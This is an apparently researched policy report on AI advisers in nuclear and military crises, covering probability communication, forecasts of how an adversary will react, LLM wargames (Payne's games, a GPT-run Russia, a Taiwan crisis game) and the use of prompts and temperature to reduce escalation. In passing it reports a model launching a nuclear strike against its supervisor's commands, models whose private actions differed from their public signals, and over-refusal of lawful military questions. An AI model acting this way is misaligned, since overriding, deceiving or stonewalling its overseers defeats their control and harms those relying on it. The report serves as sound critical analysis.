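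Clearly stated probabilities may not be enough to change people's decisions when they already trust the source. In Tao's simulated nuclear crisis, nearly a third of the people whose tool had always been right launched a strike, although it put the chance of an attack at only 67%. Rechkemmer and Yin, cited by Poelitz and colleagues, found that an AI's observed accuracy affected people's acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did.

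### Does hedging only shift the blame?

A second complaint is that caveats protect the adviser more than they help the leader. Vague words are the worst for this, because an analyst who wrote that an attack "may" happen can claim to have been right whatever follows. Giving a number prevents this, but it could lead a nervous analyst to stay close to 50%. Friedman and colleagues found the opposite in a survey, where people gave more extreme answers with numbers, but their careers didn't depend on those answers. Friedman also cites a study of 1,514 real forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident, which fits the idea that accountability makes people hedge.

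Software suppliers have a similar incentive to hedge. Adding "this assessment may be wrong" to every answer protects the supplier from blame and leaves the officer responsible, without helping the officer decide which answers to doubt. A buyer can detect this by scoring the tool's forecasts.

### From a quiz to a crisis

Most of this evidence comes from people judging puzzles, medical questions or invented military operations at a computer. Even the officials in the two surveys faced no enemy and no real consequences. Friedman describes those results as a measure of intuition and says that officials would put more effort into real decisions. But leaders under stress often have to rely on intuition, and group discussion can strengthen a shared error as well as correct it.

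The closest evidence on officials comes from studies of how they respond to human analysts' estimates, while experiments on AI uncertainty have mostly tested members of the public. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, reports that it is still unclear how professional analysts use uncertainty information from such AI systems, or how it affects their trust.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn through repeated experience to correct for an AI's misleading confidence signals, but real crises offer little such experience. Exercises could provide some if instructors score many small forecasts during each exercise and show officers the results. Instructors could also put teams under time pressure, give half of them probabilities in words and half in numbers, and include both true and false warnings.

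## Can AI foresee how an adversary will react?

The most important estimate in a plan for the use of force is usually how the adversary will respond. Military staffs already make this estimate informally when an officer plays the enemy in a wargame. An adversary-reaction assessment records it in writing for each course of action, with probabilities and evidence, so that critics can challenge specific claims rather than a general impression of the enemy.

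### What goes into the assessment

In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI to predict how adversaries will react. In Peters's invented example, the United States destroys a naval base on the Chinese island of Hainan with conventional weapons. A model might then estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii.

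An assessment should first consider what the opponent will think has happened. China keeps ballistic-missile submarines on Hainan, so its leaders might see the strike either as a limited attack on the fleet or as the start of an attempt to destroy their nuclear deterrent. Suppose planners put the chance of the more alarming reading at 30%. They think China would then have a one-in-three chance of using a nuclear weapon, compared with 3% if it saw the strike as limited. The overall chance of nuclear use is 12%, the same as in Peters's example, but the breakdown shows that most of the risk comes from the alarming reading. If sparing the submarine piers and telling Beijing so cut the chance of that reading to 10%, the risk of nuclear use would fall to about 6%.

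Next, the staff lists the adversary's possible responses and assigns each a probability, with the total adding up to 100%. The list has to be broad because planners are unlikely to prepare for a response that isn't on it. Peters's four responses, for example, leave out a cyberattack, a strike on satellites and an offer to talk.

The staff then writes down its own next move after each adversary response, such as whether the United States would bomb the mainland if China attacked Guam and Japan. A plan that looks good after one exchange can look terrible after a second. If the staff has no acceptable reply to the most likely response, it needs a different plan.

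Each forecast should list the evidence for each probability, such as doctrine, past behaviour or an intercepted order, and note which items came from the staff's files and which the model supplied. For each item, the staff should ask whether they would have expected to see it even if the forecast were wrong. Ships that leave port may be preparing to attack or trying to avoid being sunk at the pier, so their departure alone should barely change the estimate.

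### Where the better choice flips

A small change in one of these probabilities can reverse a recommendation. Suppose a strike is worth +10 to a government if the opponent yields and −40 if it retaliates, while a blockade is worth +4 if the opponent yields and −5 if it retaliates. Let *p* be the chance of retaliation, and assume for now that it is the same for both. The strike's expected value is 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* = 10 − 50*p*, and the blockade's is 4(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 4 − 9*p*.

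| Chance of retaliation | Strike | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 5.0 | 3.1 |
| 15% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 2.2 |
| 30% | −5.0 | 1.3 |

The strike and the blockade are equally good when 41*p* = 6, which means a probability of retaliation of about 15%. Below that the strike is better, and above it the blockade is. American intelligence analysts use "very unlikely" for any probability from 5% to 20%, so a tool that called retaliation "very unlikely" would leave the commander unable to choose.

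In reality, a strike is more likely than a blockade to provoke retaliation, so the staff should estimate the two chances separately. The estimate for the strike matters far more, because an error of ten percentage points changes the value of the strike by 5 and that of the blockade by only 0.9. If the staff have only one afternoon, they should spend it on the strike. The risk at which the blockade becomes the better choice also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes, which are a political judgement. If the harm from retaliation against the strike were set at 90 instead of 40, that switching point would be below 7%.

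All of this assumes that somebody can tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. Peters argues that if AI predicts an adversary's reactions better than people do, not using it would be irresponsible. The condition is a large assumption, and Peters offers no evidence for it.

### Payne's simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to testing this, because the models had to forecast their opponent's move before choosing their own. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power has better technology and more warheads, and the other has a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

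On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and its opponent's honesty. It then forecast the opponent's next move with high, medium or low confidence. Finally, it chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

The actions came from an escalation ladder of 30 options. The models received only descriptions, but Payne gave each option a number, from −95 for complete surrender, through 0 for a return to pre-crisis positions, to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. He measured forecast errors in points on this scale.

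| Model | Average error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts 200 or more too low | Average lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% | 6 too high |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% | 43 too low |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% | 55 too high |

Claude was the best forecaster and hardly leaned either way. GPT-5.2 tended to expect more restraint than it met, and Gemini more aggression.

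Payne calls the models generally accurate, but the ladder's very uneven spacing makes them look better than they are. All the conventional options, from a formal protest (3) to all-out conventional war (100), fit into less than 100 points, while the step from a nuclear threat to a nuclear strike is worth 100. A model that predicted exchanges of artillery fire on the border (60) when the adversary chose general mobilisation (100) was still within 50 points. Each forecast also had to name one move. A model that estimated a one-in-five chance of a nuclear strike could mention it in its written reasoning but not in the forecast itself. The choice between the strike and the blockade depends on exactly this kind of risk.

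### Under a deadline

The most dramatic failures came in games with a deadline. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, and whoever was ahead at that point won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models because it held back and they took advantage. With a deadline, it won six out of eight.

GPT's opponents kept forecasting restraint. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory. It noted that GPT hadn't followed through on a recent nuclear threat and suggested that GPT's resolve might be weakening. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion, but GPT threatened to destroy major cities and won. In another game, GPT had a long record of doing less than it had announced, and on turn 19 Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT instead chose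 multiple tactical nuclear strikes. In a third game, Gemini wrote that GPT's habit of making empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only another threat.

These forecasters had good evidence about how their opponent behaved when it could wait, but they relied on that evidence to predict what it would do once it had run out of time. Human analysts make the same mistake, and this case gives planners no reason to hope that a machine will avoid it.

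The deadline may not be the only cause. Two of the scenarios with time limits also encouraged nuclear use. In one, both players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in the other, that all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. But in a third scenario, a race for mining rights with a deadline and no mention of nuclear weapons, GPT reached the nuclear rungs in both of its games and won both. The deadline therefore probably matters in its own right, though 21 games in all are too few to estimate its effect reliably.

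### What the 95% means

In 95% of the simulated games, both sides made nuclear signals, for instance by announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Peters misreports this figure as the share of conflicts in which AI used nuclear weapons. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) is accurate.

Payne is partly responsible for the confusion, because he also gives 95% as the share of games with "tactical nuclear use". That category covers every rung from 450 up, including two, at 850 and 950, that only threaten a strategic strike. He mentions only three cases where a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so actual use was probably common, but the paper gives no separate figure for it.

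By the same broad count, Claude reached the level of tactical use in 12 of its 14 games (86%), Gemini in 11 (79%) and GPT in nine (64%). GPT did so in one of its six open-ended games but in all eight with a deadline.

Full nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT reached it twice through the game's accident rule, which gave every nuclear-level move a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a move one to three rungs higher. GPT had chosen a final warning in one of those games and tactical strikes in the other. A critical blog post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, takes its title from this count of two to one. The count is accurate, but three events are too few to support a general claim about likelihood.

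No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest move any model made was to return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to concede.

The game's rules are a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side with the higher move gained territory in proportion to the gap, and players couldn't trade one concession for another, so a player who wanted to win had little reason to concede. The result therefore can't show that these models would advise a real government never to compromise. But it does show how such a game could mislead a staff that used it to test plans. Opponents stepped down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, and a simulated enemy that never gives ground will make every attempt at a settlement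 look hopeless.

A more basic problem is that the models were forecasting one another. Language models learn from much the same writing, so another model may be easier to predict than a politburo, or just hard to predict in a different way. An article in War on the Rocks calls it a "category error" to treat such games as wargaming, because wargaming is a way to study how people think. Payne accepts part of this criticism, since he considers simulation useful only after researchers have compared it with known patterns of human reasoning. Although his games are good evidence about how models behave, they are only weak evidence about whether models can foresee what a government will do.

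### An AI-run Russia

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia run by ChatGPT 4.0, which was already an old model. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, escorted by warships, inside Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.

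The institute simulated Russia by giving a model a long prompt. The prompt assigned weights to Russian priorities and to institutions such as the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the security services, with the most weight on Putin's regime. The weights shifted slightly in response to events. For example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1 if NATO used force. A penalty for escalation averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. On each turn, the model had to combine these factors into one national decision. A gamemaster checked the decision for obvious errors but didn't rewrite it.

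The players found much of the result credible. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and began deniable underwater operations. These moves split the NATO side between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the public argument, which is the kind of division a good human opponent tries to cause.

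Four outside specialists on Russia also reviewed the game and thought the model too sensible. It never made a nuclear threat, tried a private approach from one head of state to another, or acted disproportionately. One specialist remarked that the Kremlin isn't always associated with being logical and measured. Some participants felt that the pressure came on schedule regardless of what NATO did. Others complained that they couldn't work out what Russia wanted, because the model's short rationales covered what a move achieved but not why the model chose it over the alternatives.

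The model also made factual mistakes. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland, and based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on a maritime treaty that doesn't provide for one. The Latvian attaché caught the second error during play. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

A newer model might still be too sensible, because the designers wrote much of that restraint into the prompt. They penalised escalation, and the model was cautious. They described institutions but not Putin's temper or appetite for risk, and the model's decisions resembled a committee's. They also left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, which Wolfe thinks may explain why the model gave too little weight to aggressive covert operations. Payne's game rewarded the more escalatory move, and his models escalated. In both cases the simulated adversary's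 behaviour reflected its instructions at least as much as any knowledge of a real one, so an officer who reads a model's forecast of Russian behaviour needs to see the prompt as well.

Wolfe proposes a profile of the leader, with triggers such as humiliation that sharply raise the leader's tolerance for risk. This might make the game more lifelike, but it would also give the designers another setting to guess at. The attachés could only judge whether the result looked Russian, and Wolfe acknowledges that nobody could check whether Russia would have done the same. The game also had no human team playing Russia for comparison. A plausible opponent may be enough for training, since it forces players to think about moves they hadn't expected, but it isn't enough for producing a probability that decides between a strike and a blockade.

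### Seeing the other side's fear

Some opponents escalate out of fear, which leaders easily miss because they know, or think they know, that their own intentions are defensive. International relations scholars Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes believe AI could help. In their policy brief, published in Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025), they use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for a leader's openness to the possibility that the other side is acting out of fear and that the leader's own actions helped cause it.

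Holmes and Wheeler argue that software could search historical and current data for patterns that human analysts overlook, and so help leaders recognise an adversary's fear. It would also bring an unemotional perspective, according to Scimex's *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, a press summary of their research. They examine the Cuban Missile Crisis and Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons and worried some Soviet officials. They admit that a machine can't feel fear or trust, and that leaders who rely on it may neglect the personal contact that builds trust.

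Johnson (2026), in *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, expects the opposite effect from systems that generate scenarios of an enemy's intentions. Vivid and fluent scenarios could make unlikely disasters seem normal, and the systems could present an ambiguous act as clear evidence of hostile intent. Governments might then act on the forecast and frighten the other side into fulfilling it.

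In one of Johnson's fictional crises, an American system estimates an 82% chance of Chinese missile strikes within 96 hours. American forces raise their alert and disperse their aircraft as a precaution. A Chinese system wrongly classifies these moves as preparation to attack and recommends that China ready its forces. China then moves its missile brigades, also as a precaution, but the American system counts this as further evidence of a coming strike and raises its estimate to 95%.

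Johnson also cites a real case from 2025, when Iran answered American strikes by firing at a US base in Qatar in a way designed to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognised the restraint, but Johnson thinks an AI system might have recorded only an attack. That seems doubtful for a current language model, which could easily describe the attack as a face-saving gesture if it had access to the news. The worry is fairer for software that sorts events into fixed categories such as "hostile" and "not hostile".

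Neither side of this dispute has run an experiment. Holmes and Wheeler rely on thought experiments about past crises, and Johnson relies on fictional future ones, written partly with ChatGPT. Payne's transcripts provide a little evidence, but it is mixed. In one game Claude wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for a planned first strike, and it de-escalated. In another it identified a dangerous spiral but still chose a series of nuclear strikes, arguing that backing down would look weak to every rival. So a model can describe the opponent's fear, as Holmes and Wheeler hope, without giving it much weight when choosing what to do. Describing that fear may be enough for an adviser, because the leader makes the decision.

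Whether the leader takes in the adversary's fears depends on what the display shows. Johnson's concern is well founded if it gives a single figure for hostile intent. Tao's experiment showed that a tool with a perfect record can lead some people to launch on a false warning. A display would come much closer to what Holmes and Wheeler want if it set out the strongest case that the adversary is acting out of fear beside the strongest case that it is acting out of aggression, with the evidence for each and a list of what the leader's own side has done in the past week. Staff could also prompt a model to consider unwanted adversary responses before it recommends anything, though that is a much smaller step than a full assessment.

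### Mirror-imaging

Analysts use the term mirror-imaging for the assumption that an opponent thinks as they do. Payne found a clear case in his games and calls it projection. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but on the middle rungs of the escalation ladder it went further than it had signaled 70% of the time. Payne considers this a strategy, but GPT-5.2, which mostly kept to its own signals, concluded that Claude had "poor self-calibration" or couldn't control its own escalation.

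The sensible Russia in the Svalbard game may be another case of mirror-imaging, although the model would be reflecting the reasonable prose it was trained on more than any one person. Lamparth and colleagues found a similar problem in older models, which behaved much the same whether the simulated players were pacifists or sociopaths.

A staff can check for this with little effort by keeping the forces and the crisis the same, changing only the description of the opposing leader, and asking for the forecast again. If the tool gives nearly the same probabilities for a cautious technocrat and a gambler, it isn't modelling the leader at all. Different probabilities are only limited evidence that it is, because the difference may come from a stereotype, as may the nuclear benchmark's high rates for North Korea.

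### An opponent that lies

An adversary has a strong incentive to mislead anyone forecasting its actions. In Payne's games, each model could see its opponent's signals and actions from the last five turns, and major betrayals for longer. Claude's opponents could see that it tended to go further than it had signalled when stakes were high, but they didn't adapt. Its honesty when stakes were low seems to have made it credible.

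Real deception is harder to spot, because a government can forge the record. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who wrote another brief in Erskine's collection, lists data poisoning by another state among the ways AI could cause a mistaken use of force. An enemy gains more from manipulating a signal when a forecast depends heavily on it. If the enemy knows that a tool counts fuel convoys, for example, it can send out empty trucks or move the fuel at night.

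The evidence column of the assessment offers some protection against deception. Statements and parades are easy to fake, but an opponent is less likely to move scarce air defences away from the capital for show, because doing so leaves the capital less protected. Analysts can rate each item by how hard it would be to fake, then remove the easy ones and check whether the forecast still holds. They should also write down what a patient deceiver would have done so far. GPT's long restraint was equally consistent with a player that would never use nuclear weapons and one that would use them only on the last turn. Gemini's analysis had included the second possibility, and a form that required a probability for it might have kept it in the forecast.

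### Closed regimes and missing wars

Planners know least about some of the opponents they most want to forecast. McDermott (2026) points out in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that many leaders of newer nuclear powers head personal regimes, where institutions and public opinion do little to restrain them. Their own biases, such as overconfidence, therefore have more influence on what the state does. Forecasting such a state means forecasting one person, whose private conversations rarely become public. A language model's training data about that person consists mainly of propaganda and foreign commentary. According to Johnson, the CIA has experimented with a chatbot that simulates conversations with world leaders. Classified reports would help fill the gap in the data, but they would also introduce any disinformation the regime has planted.

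There is no record of nuclear war between states. Paul Scharre, an analyst of military AI, told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI should be expected to "fail catastrophically" in a situation like a nuclear crisis, because it can't adapt to anything outside its training data. That is no longer convincing as a general claim about AI, since models now solve mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve. But unlike a mathematical proof, a forecast of what a cornered leader will do can't be checked until the leader acts.

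AI can also be used to map the routes a crisis could take, instead of predicting which one it will take. Leo Keay argues for this use in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*. Keay gives a model doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, then runs scenarios such as a war over Taiwan in 2030 hundreds of times. In these runs, first use of nuclear weapons tends to come when a state is about to lose a regional war, not when the state itself is about to fall. Keay reports that human tabletop exercises led to the same conclusion, but insights from such exercises also went into the simulations, so the two results aren't fully independent. Nor is the share of runs that end in nuclear use the probability of nuclear war. Still, the simulations can reveal a route that nobody on the staff had thought of, even if they aren't calibrated.

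A ministry that also wants probabilities can build a record of a tool's forecasts on smaller events. Rivals react every month to naval transits, arms sales, sanctions and exercises, so the ministry could score each forecast within weeks. Human analysts should forecast the same events to show whether the tool beats them. A bad record would be reason enough to drop the tool, while a good one would justify some trust in ordinary times but much less in a crisis, because Payne's models also forecast well enough until the deadline approached. None of these studies compared plans made with a reaction assessment to plans made without one, so its effect on decisions is also unknown.

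For rare and terrible cases, an honest assessment will give a wide range. Suppose the tool and the analysts can only put the chance of retaliation between 5% and 30%. The expected value of the strike then ranges from +7.5 to −5, and that of the blockade from +3.6 to +1.3. A leader who can't narrow the range has a good reason to prefer the blockade, because it has the higher expected value at every risk above 15% and stays positive across the whole range. A leader who prefers the strike is assuming the risk is in the lower part of the range, and should have to say what evidence supports that.

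## Can instructions make the advice less escalatory, and is that better?

If a planning tool recommends force too readily, its users can change the instructions that accompany every question, or a setting that controls how random the answers are, without retraining the model. Elbaum and Panter, researchers at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, tried both in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They reused the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, in which one model plays all eight nations, but kept only the scenario that begins without a conflict. They chose Mistral-7B, a small model with little training in avoiding harmful answers, because they expected it to be hard to restrain.

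### Fifty more words in the prompt

The original prompt is about 1,800 words long. Elbaum and Panter tested three additions of about fifty words, each on its own.

One addition was a summary of research on escalation. ChatGPT condensed a review written for military planners into five reminders, such as that adversaries may see offensive weapons as a threat and may misread new technologies. The other two additions made each nation write down private thoughts before it acted. In one version, it had to think about how to pursue its objectives "while reducing the chances of unintended and undesired adversary responses," and in the other, about strategies for de-escalation.

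Each action in the game scores between −2 points, for peaceful steps such as opening talks or disarming, and 60, for a nuclear strike, so one strike cancels out thirty peaceful steps. Elbaum and Panter averaged the scores per nation over ten games for each condition.

| Change to the model | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of escalation research | about 5.9 | 8% |
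| Reflection on unwanted adversary responses | 4.61 | 28% |
| Reflection on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Reminding the model of the research had little effect, while making it write out its own analysis had much more. The reflection on de-escalation had the largest effect, which is unsurprising because the prompt steered the model toward that result. The 28% drop is more interesting because that prompt had the model consider the adversary's response but left the choice of action open. It is also less certain, since among the prompts, Elbaum and Panter report a statistically significant drop only for the reflection on de-escalation.

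With that reflection, violent actions fell by more than 80%. Nuclear actions fell to none, from 0.08 per nation per game, or about six across the ten baseline games.

### Temperature

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then drawing one. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens those probabilities before the draw. At 1.0 the model uses them as they are, and at 0.5 it squares each one and rescales them to add up to 100%.

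Suppose the next word in a model's recommendation is "negotiate" with a probability of 70%, "blockade" with 25% and "strike" with 5%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about 88%, 11% and 0.5%. At 0.01, the model writes "negotiate" almost every time. Lowering the temperature therefore removes rare escalatory choices, which probably explains much of the improvement in Elbaum and Panter's game.

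Lowering a model's temperature makes its answers more predictable, but it makes them more peaceful only if the most likely answer was already peaceful. If the most likely answer was to strike, the model would recommend striking more often. In the 2025 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, every model ran at a temperature of zero, and some still readily recommended force.

Many users can no longer change the temperature setting. Google tells developers that its newest Gemini models ignore it and that later ones will return an error if a request includes it. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 already rejects any value but the default. Users on OpenAI's developer forum quote a similar error message in a thread titled *GPT-5 models*. Even where the setting still works, Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that values below 1.0 can cause looping or worse performance.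 A ministry that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can still lower the temperature, but users of most of the leading commercial models must rely on the prompt instead.

### Are calls for restrictions premature?

Elbaum and Panter conclude that their results make calls to restrict language models in national security "premature". They are responding to people such as the designers of the original game, who urge policymakers to be cautious about proposals to use these models in a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. One of the designers, Max Lamparth, goes further in Carnegie Council's *Risking Escalation for the Sake of Efficiency* (2024) and calls for an international treaty to postpone military use until developers can guarantee how a model will behave, or until states agree on just causes for using one. Lamparth accepts that developers could train a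 model to be peaceful, but argues that the training would create only a tendency, which a few words of gibberish in the prompt might undo.

A lower average doesn't address that argument, because Lamparth is worried about the rare catastrophic answer. Ten games without a nuclear strike are weak evidence that strikes are rare. If a quarter of all games included one, a run of ten without any would still happen about 6% of the time. More games would give a better estimate of how often strikes happen, but they wouldn't correct for the model's own leanings. War on the Rocks compares rerunning one model to reweighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

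The restrained nations also kept escalating, but more slowly. By the last day, the average score had reached 11.1 in the baseline games and 6.5 with the reflection on de-escalation.

A more important limit for real advice is that Elbaum and Panter gave the same addition to all eight nations, so every government in the game became more careful at once. A defence ministry can add a sentence to its own tool but not to its rival's. The game also does not measure whether a nation achieved its aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. A country that gave up a province without a fight could therefore get an excellent score.

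They also argue that governments will use these models whatever researchers recommend, and the Pentagon's adoption of Maven and GenAI.mil has borne out that prediction. This is a good reason to study prompts, but not a reason to think that restrictions would be a mistake. The experiment shows that nobody should judge a model's advice from a single prompt, whether the results are alarming or reassuring.

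### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment on a leading model, but other evidence suggests that short instructions still work. Chupilkin found that a sentence about being tested for alignment made all 20 models less willing to start a war.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) comes closest to a test of peaceful prompts. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played the governments and NATO in a dispute over Greenland. With a neutral prompt, 10.7% of moves were escalatory. The share was 28.6% when the prompt stressed possible American coercion and 10.9% when it stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination.

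Adl and Williams take this as evidence that legal language strongly reduces escalation. But the models saw the legal prompt instead of the coercive one, so the fair comparison is with the neutral prompt, and the legal prompt made no difference relative to that. A mixed condition, which presumably combined the legal and coercive prompts, would be a better test, but they don't report its escalation rate in their main results. The data are also a problem because, by their own count, a mock program produced 317 of the 2,572 English-language games behind these figures.

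The better-supported finding is that the coercive prompt made all eight models more aggressive, but by very different amounts. On an index that combines escalation, lying and breaking norms, Kimi K2.6's score rose by 0.183 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 0.015. An instruction that restrains one model may therefore have almost no effect on another.

A reflection prompt may even make the advice more escalatory, just as the president's orders made GPT-3.5 open fire more often in the wargame by Lamparth and colleagues. Anthropic advises developers to delete instructions to double-check from prompts they wrote for older models, because Claude Opus 5 checks its work unprompted and those instructions make it check too much. A reflection prompt could have the same problem, so staff should retest its wording whenever the model changes.

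The newest models reason at length before they answer, even without a reflection prompt, but better reasoning did not remove the risk of catastrophic choices in a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues. The study, described in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), covered 12 models, including OpenAI's early reasoning models. In some simulations, a model launched a nuclear strike in violation of its supervisor's commands. A request to reflect is not a hard limit either, since a model can ignore even a direct order.

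An officer checking whether an instruction has worked could miss an increase in the severity of a model's actions by judging only the tone of its explanations. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models four crisis exercises that American students had already played. The models explained their choices in the language of stability and cooperation and said little about what an adversary might be trying to do. Yet all six chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The students' choices also became more severe, so the models' shift may have been a sensible response to events.

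### Training and doctrine

Elbaum and Panter suggest two stronger remedies, which are connecting the model to documents on escalation or fine-tuning it, meaning training it further on specialised examples. Fine-tuned models are already on the market. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, lists Defense Llama, which drafts courses of action and analyses adversaries. Scale AI made it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.

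*Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes models trained on 336 military doctrine publications and on records of campaigns since 1900. It reports near-expert strategic reasoning, but the aims were consistency with doctrine and better forecasts rather than restraint. Much of doctrine is about how to win, so a model that follows it faithfully could well become more forceful.

Training for harmlessness can also make models refuse legitimate questions. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested models on military questions with lawful answers and counted how often they refused to choose one. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 hardly ever refused, but DeepSeek R1 did so in nine categories of doctrine. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Llama model refused some questions about weapons control status, the rules for when air defenders may fire. Overly timid advice is harder to notice than a refusal because it looks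 like any other advice.

### A crisis in the Taiwan Strait

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a crisis game held in December 2023 by the George Mason University institute that later ran the Svalbard game. Two groups faced the same crisis as deputies on the US National Security Council. One group was nine people, many of them former officials. In the other, GPT-4 played all nine deputies. Institute staff played China and responded to each group separately over three turns.

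The crisis began when an American destroyer broke down near the strait and Chinese ships surrounded it. The human council ordered the navy to reach the ship, with lethal force if necessary. The AI council told the navy to act only in defence and asked for high-level talks. China then moved to block trade routes, and cyberattacks hit Taiwan. The human council threatened to escort merchant ships through the strait and ordered a covert cyber operation against China's jamming. The AI council strengthened Taiwan's cyber defences, put sanctions on some Chinese commanders and proposed limited trade restrictions.

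In the last turn, a laser disabled an American satellite and Chinese troops gathered opposite Kinmen and Matsu, small Taiwanese-held islands near the mainland. The human council warned that it would treat an attack on a satellite as an act of war and would defend Taiwan's main island, and China backed down. When China faced the AI council, it seized the small islands and continued its blockade to prepare for an invasion.

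The human council had decided not to fight for Kinmen and Matsu, which it thought indefensible. The AI council raised readiness and prepared a rapid response when troops gathered near the islands. The debriefing revealed that this came too late to change the China team's mind, because two turns of caution had already convinced the team that the AI council wouldn't fight.

The game shows how restraint can invite aggression, which is the classic objection to it. An opponent watches a series of reasonable, moderate decisions and concludes that it can take what it wants. None of those decisions looks like a mistake by itself, and most would score well on Elbaum and Panter's scale.

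A single game can't show how often this happens, or even that the caution caused the attack. The China players were Americans, who may have responded to threats as Americans would. They heard some of the human council's discussions, so they may have had better evidence of its resolve than a real Chinese government would. They presumably also knew which council was the machine. The game also ended before the consequences of escorting ships through a blockade became clear. If the human council's approach had a 10% chance of starting a war, it would still look wise in nine games out of ten.

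Not all of the AI council's advice was worse. It proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda. The human players said afterwards that they would probably have considered such ideas, and often adopted them, if anyone had suggested them.

Payne's simulated crises provide evidence both for and against restraint. GPT-5.2 lost its open-ended games against other models because it held back, but Payne found that threats led opponents to escalate more often than to comply, and that conflicts sped up when both sides had a reputation for carrying out their threats. His models never used the concessions available to them, so the games can't show whether a well-timed concession would have worked better than restraint or threats.

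Whether restraint or a show of force is better depends largely on the opponent. Suppose an opportunist would respond to restraint by taking the islands, a loss of 10, but would give up if faced with a show of force. A frightened opponent would calm down if shown restraint, but would respond to a show of force by striking first, a loss of 20. The other two outcomes involve no loss. If *q* is the probability that the opponent is an opportunist, the expected loss is 10*q* from restraint and 20(1 − *q*) from a show of force, so restraint is better when *q* is below two-thirds. A standing instruction to prefer de-escalation amounts to assuming that *q* is below two-thirds for every opponent, which is what the staff should be trying to find out.

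### Who decides how cautious the tool is?

Elbaum and Panter write that some escalation is desirable in a real crisis, so they don't want to eliminate escalatory advice, and that users should align the model with their own needs. This is reasonable, but it would let a commander who already wants to strike write a prompt that produces advice in favor of striking.

Leaving the prompt alone doesn't make a model neutral. In Drinkall's 90 simulated conflicts, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Drinkall points out that an armed force that picks one of these models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. A procurement office may pick a model on price and speed without noticing that it is also accepting that risk.

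Hidden instructions make it harder to tell why a model advises caution. After the Taiwan game, the human players guessed that GPT-4's guardrails had made it so cautious. Jaffer and Jones considered the prompts and training data as other possible causes, but couldn't tell which was responsible. A president who receives cautious advice needs to know whether the caution comes from the facts of the crisis or from an instruction the supplier wrote before the crisis began.

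Elected leaders should set the general balance between defending an ally and risking war, because that is a political decision. The ministry should turn that balance into instructions and test them, and the supplier shouldn't be able to change them without telling anyone. The officer who reads the advice should see the instructions next to it.

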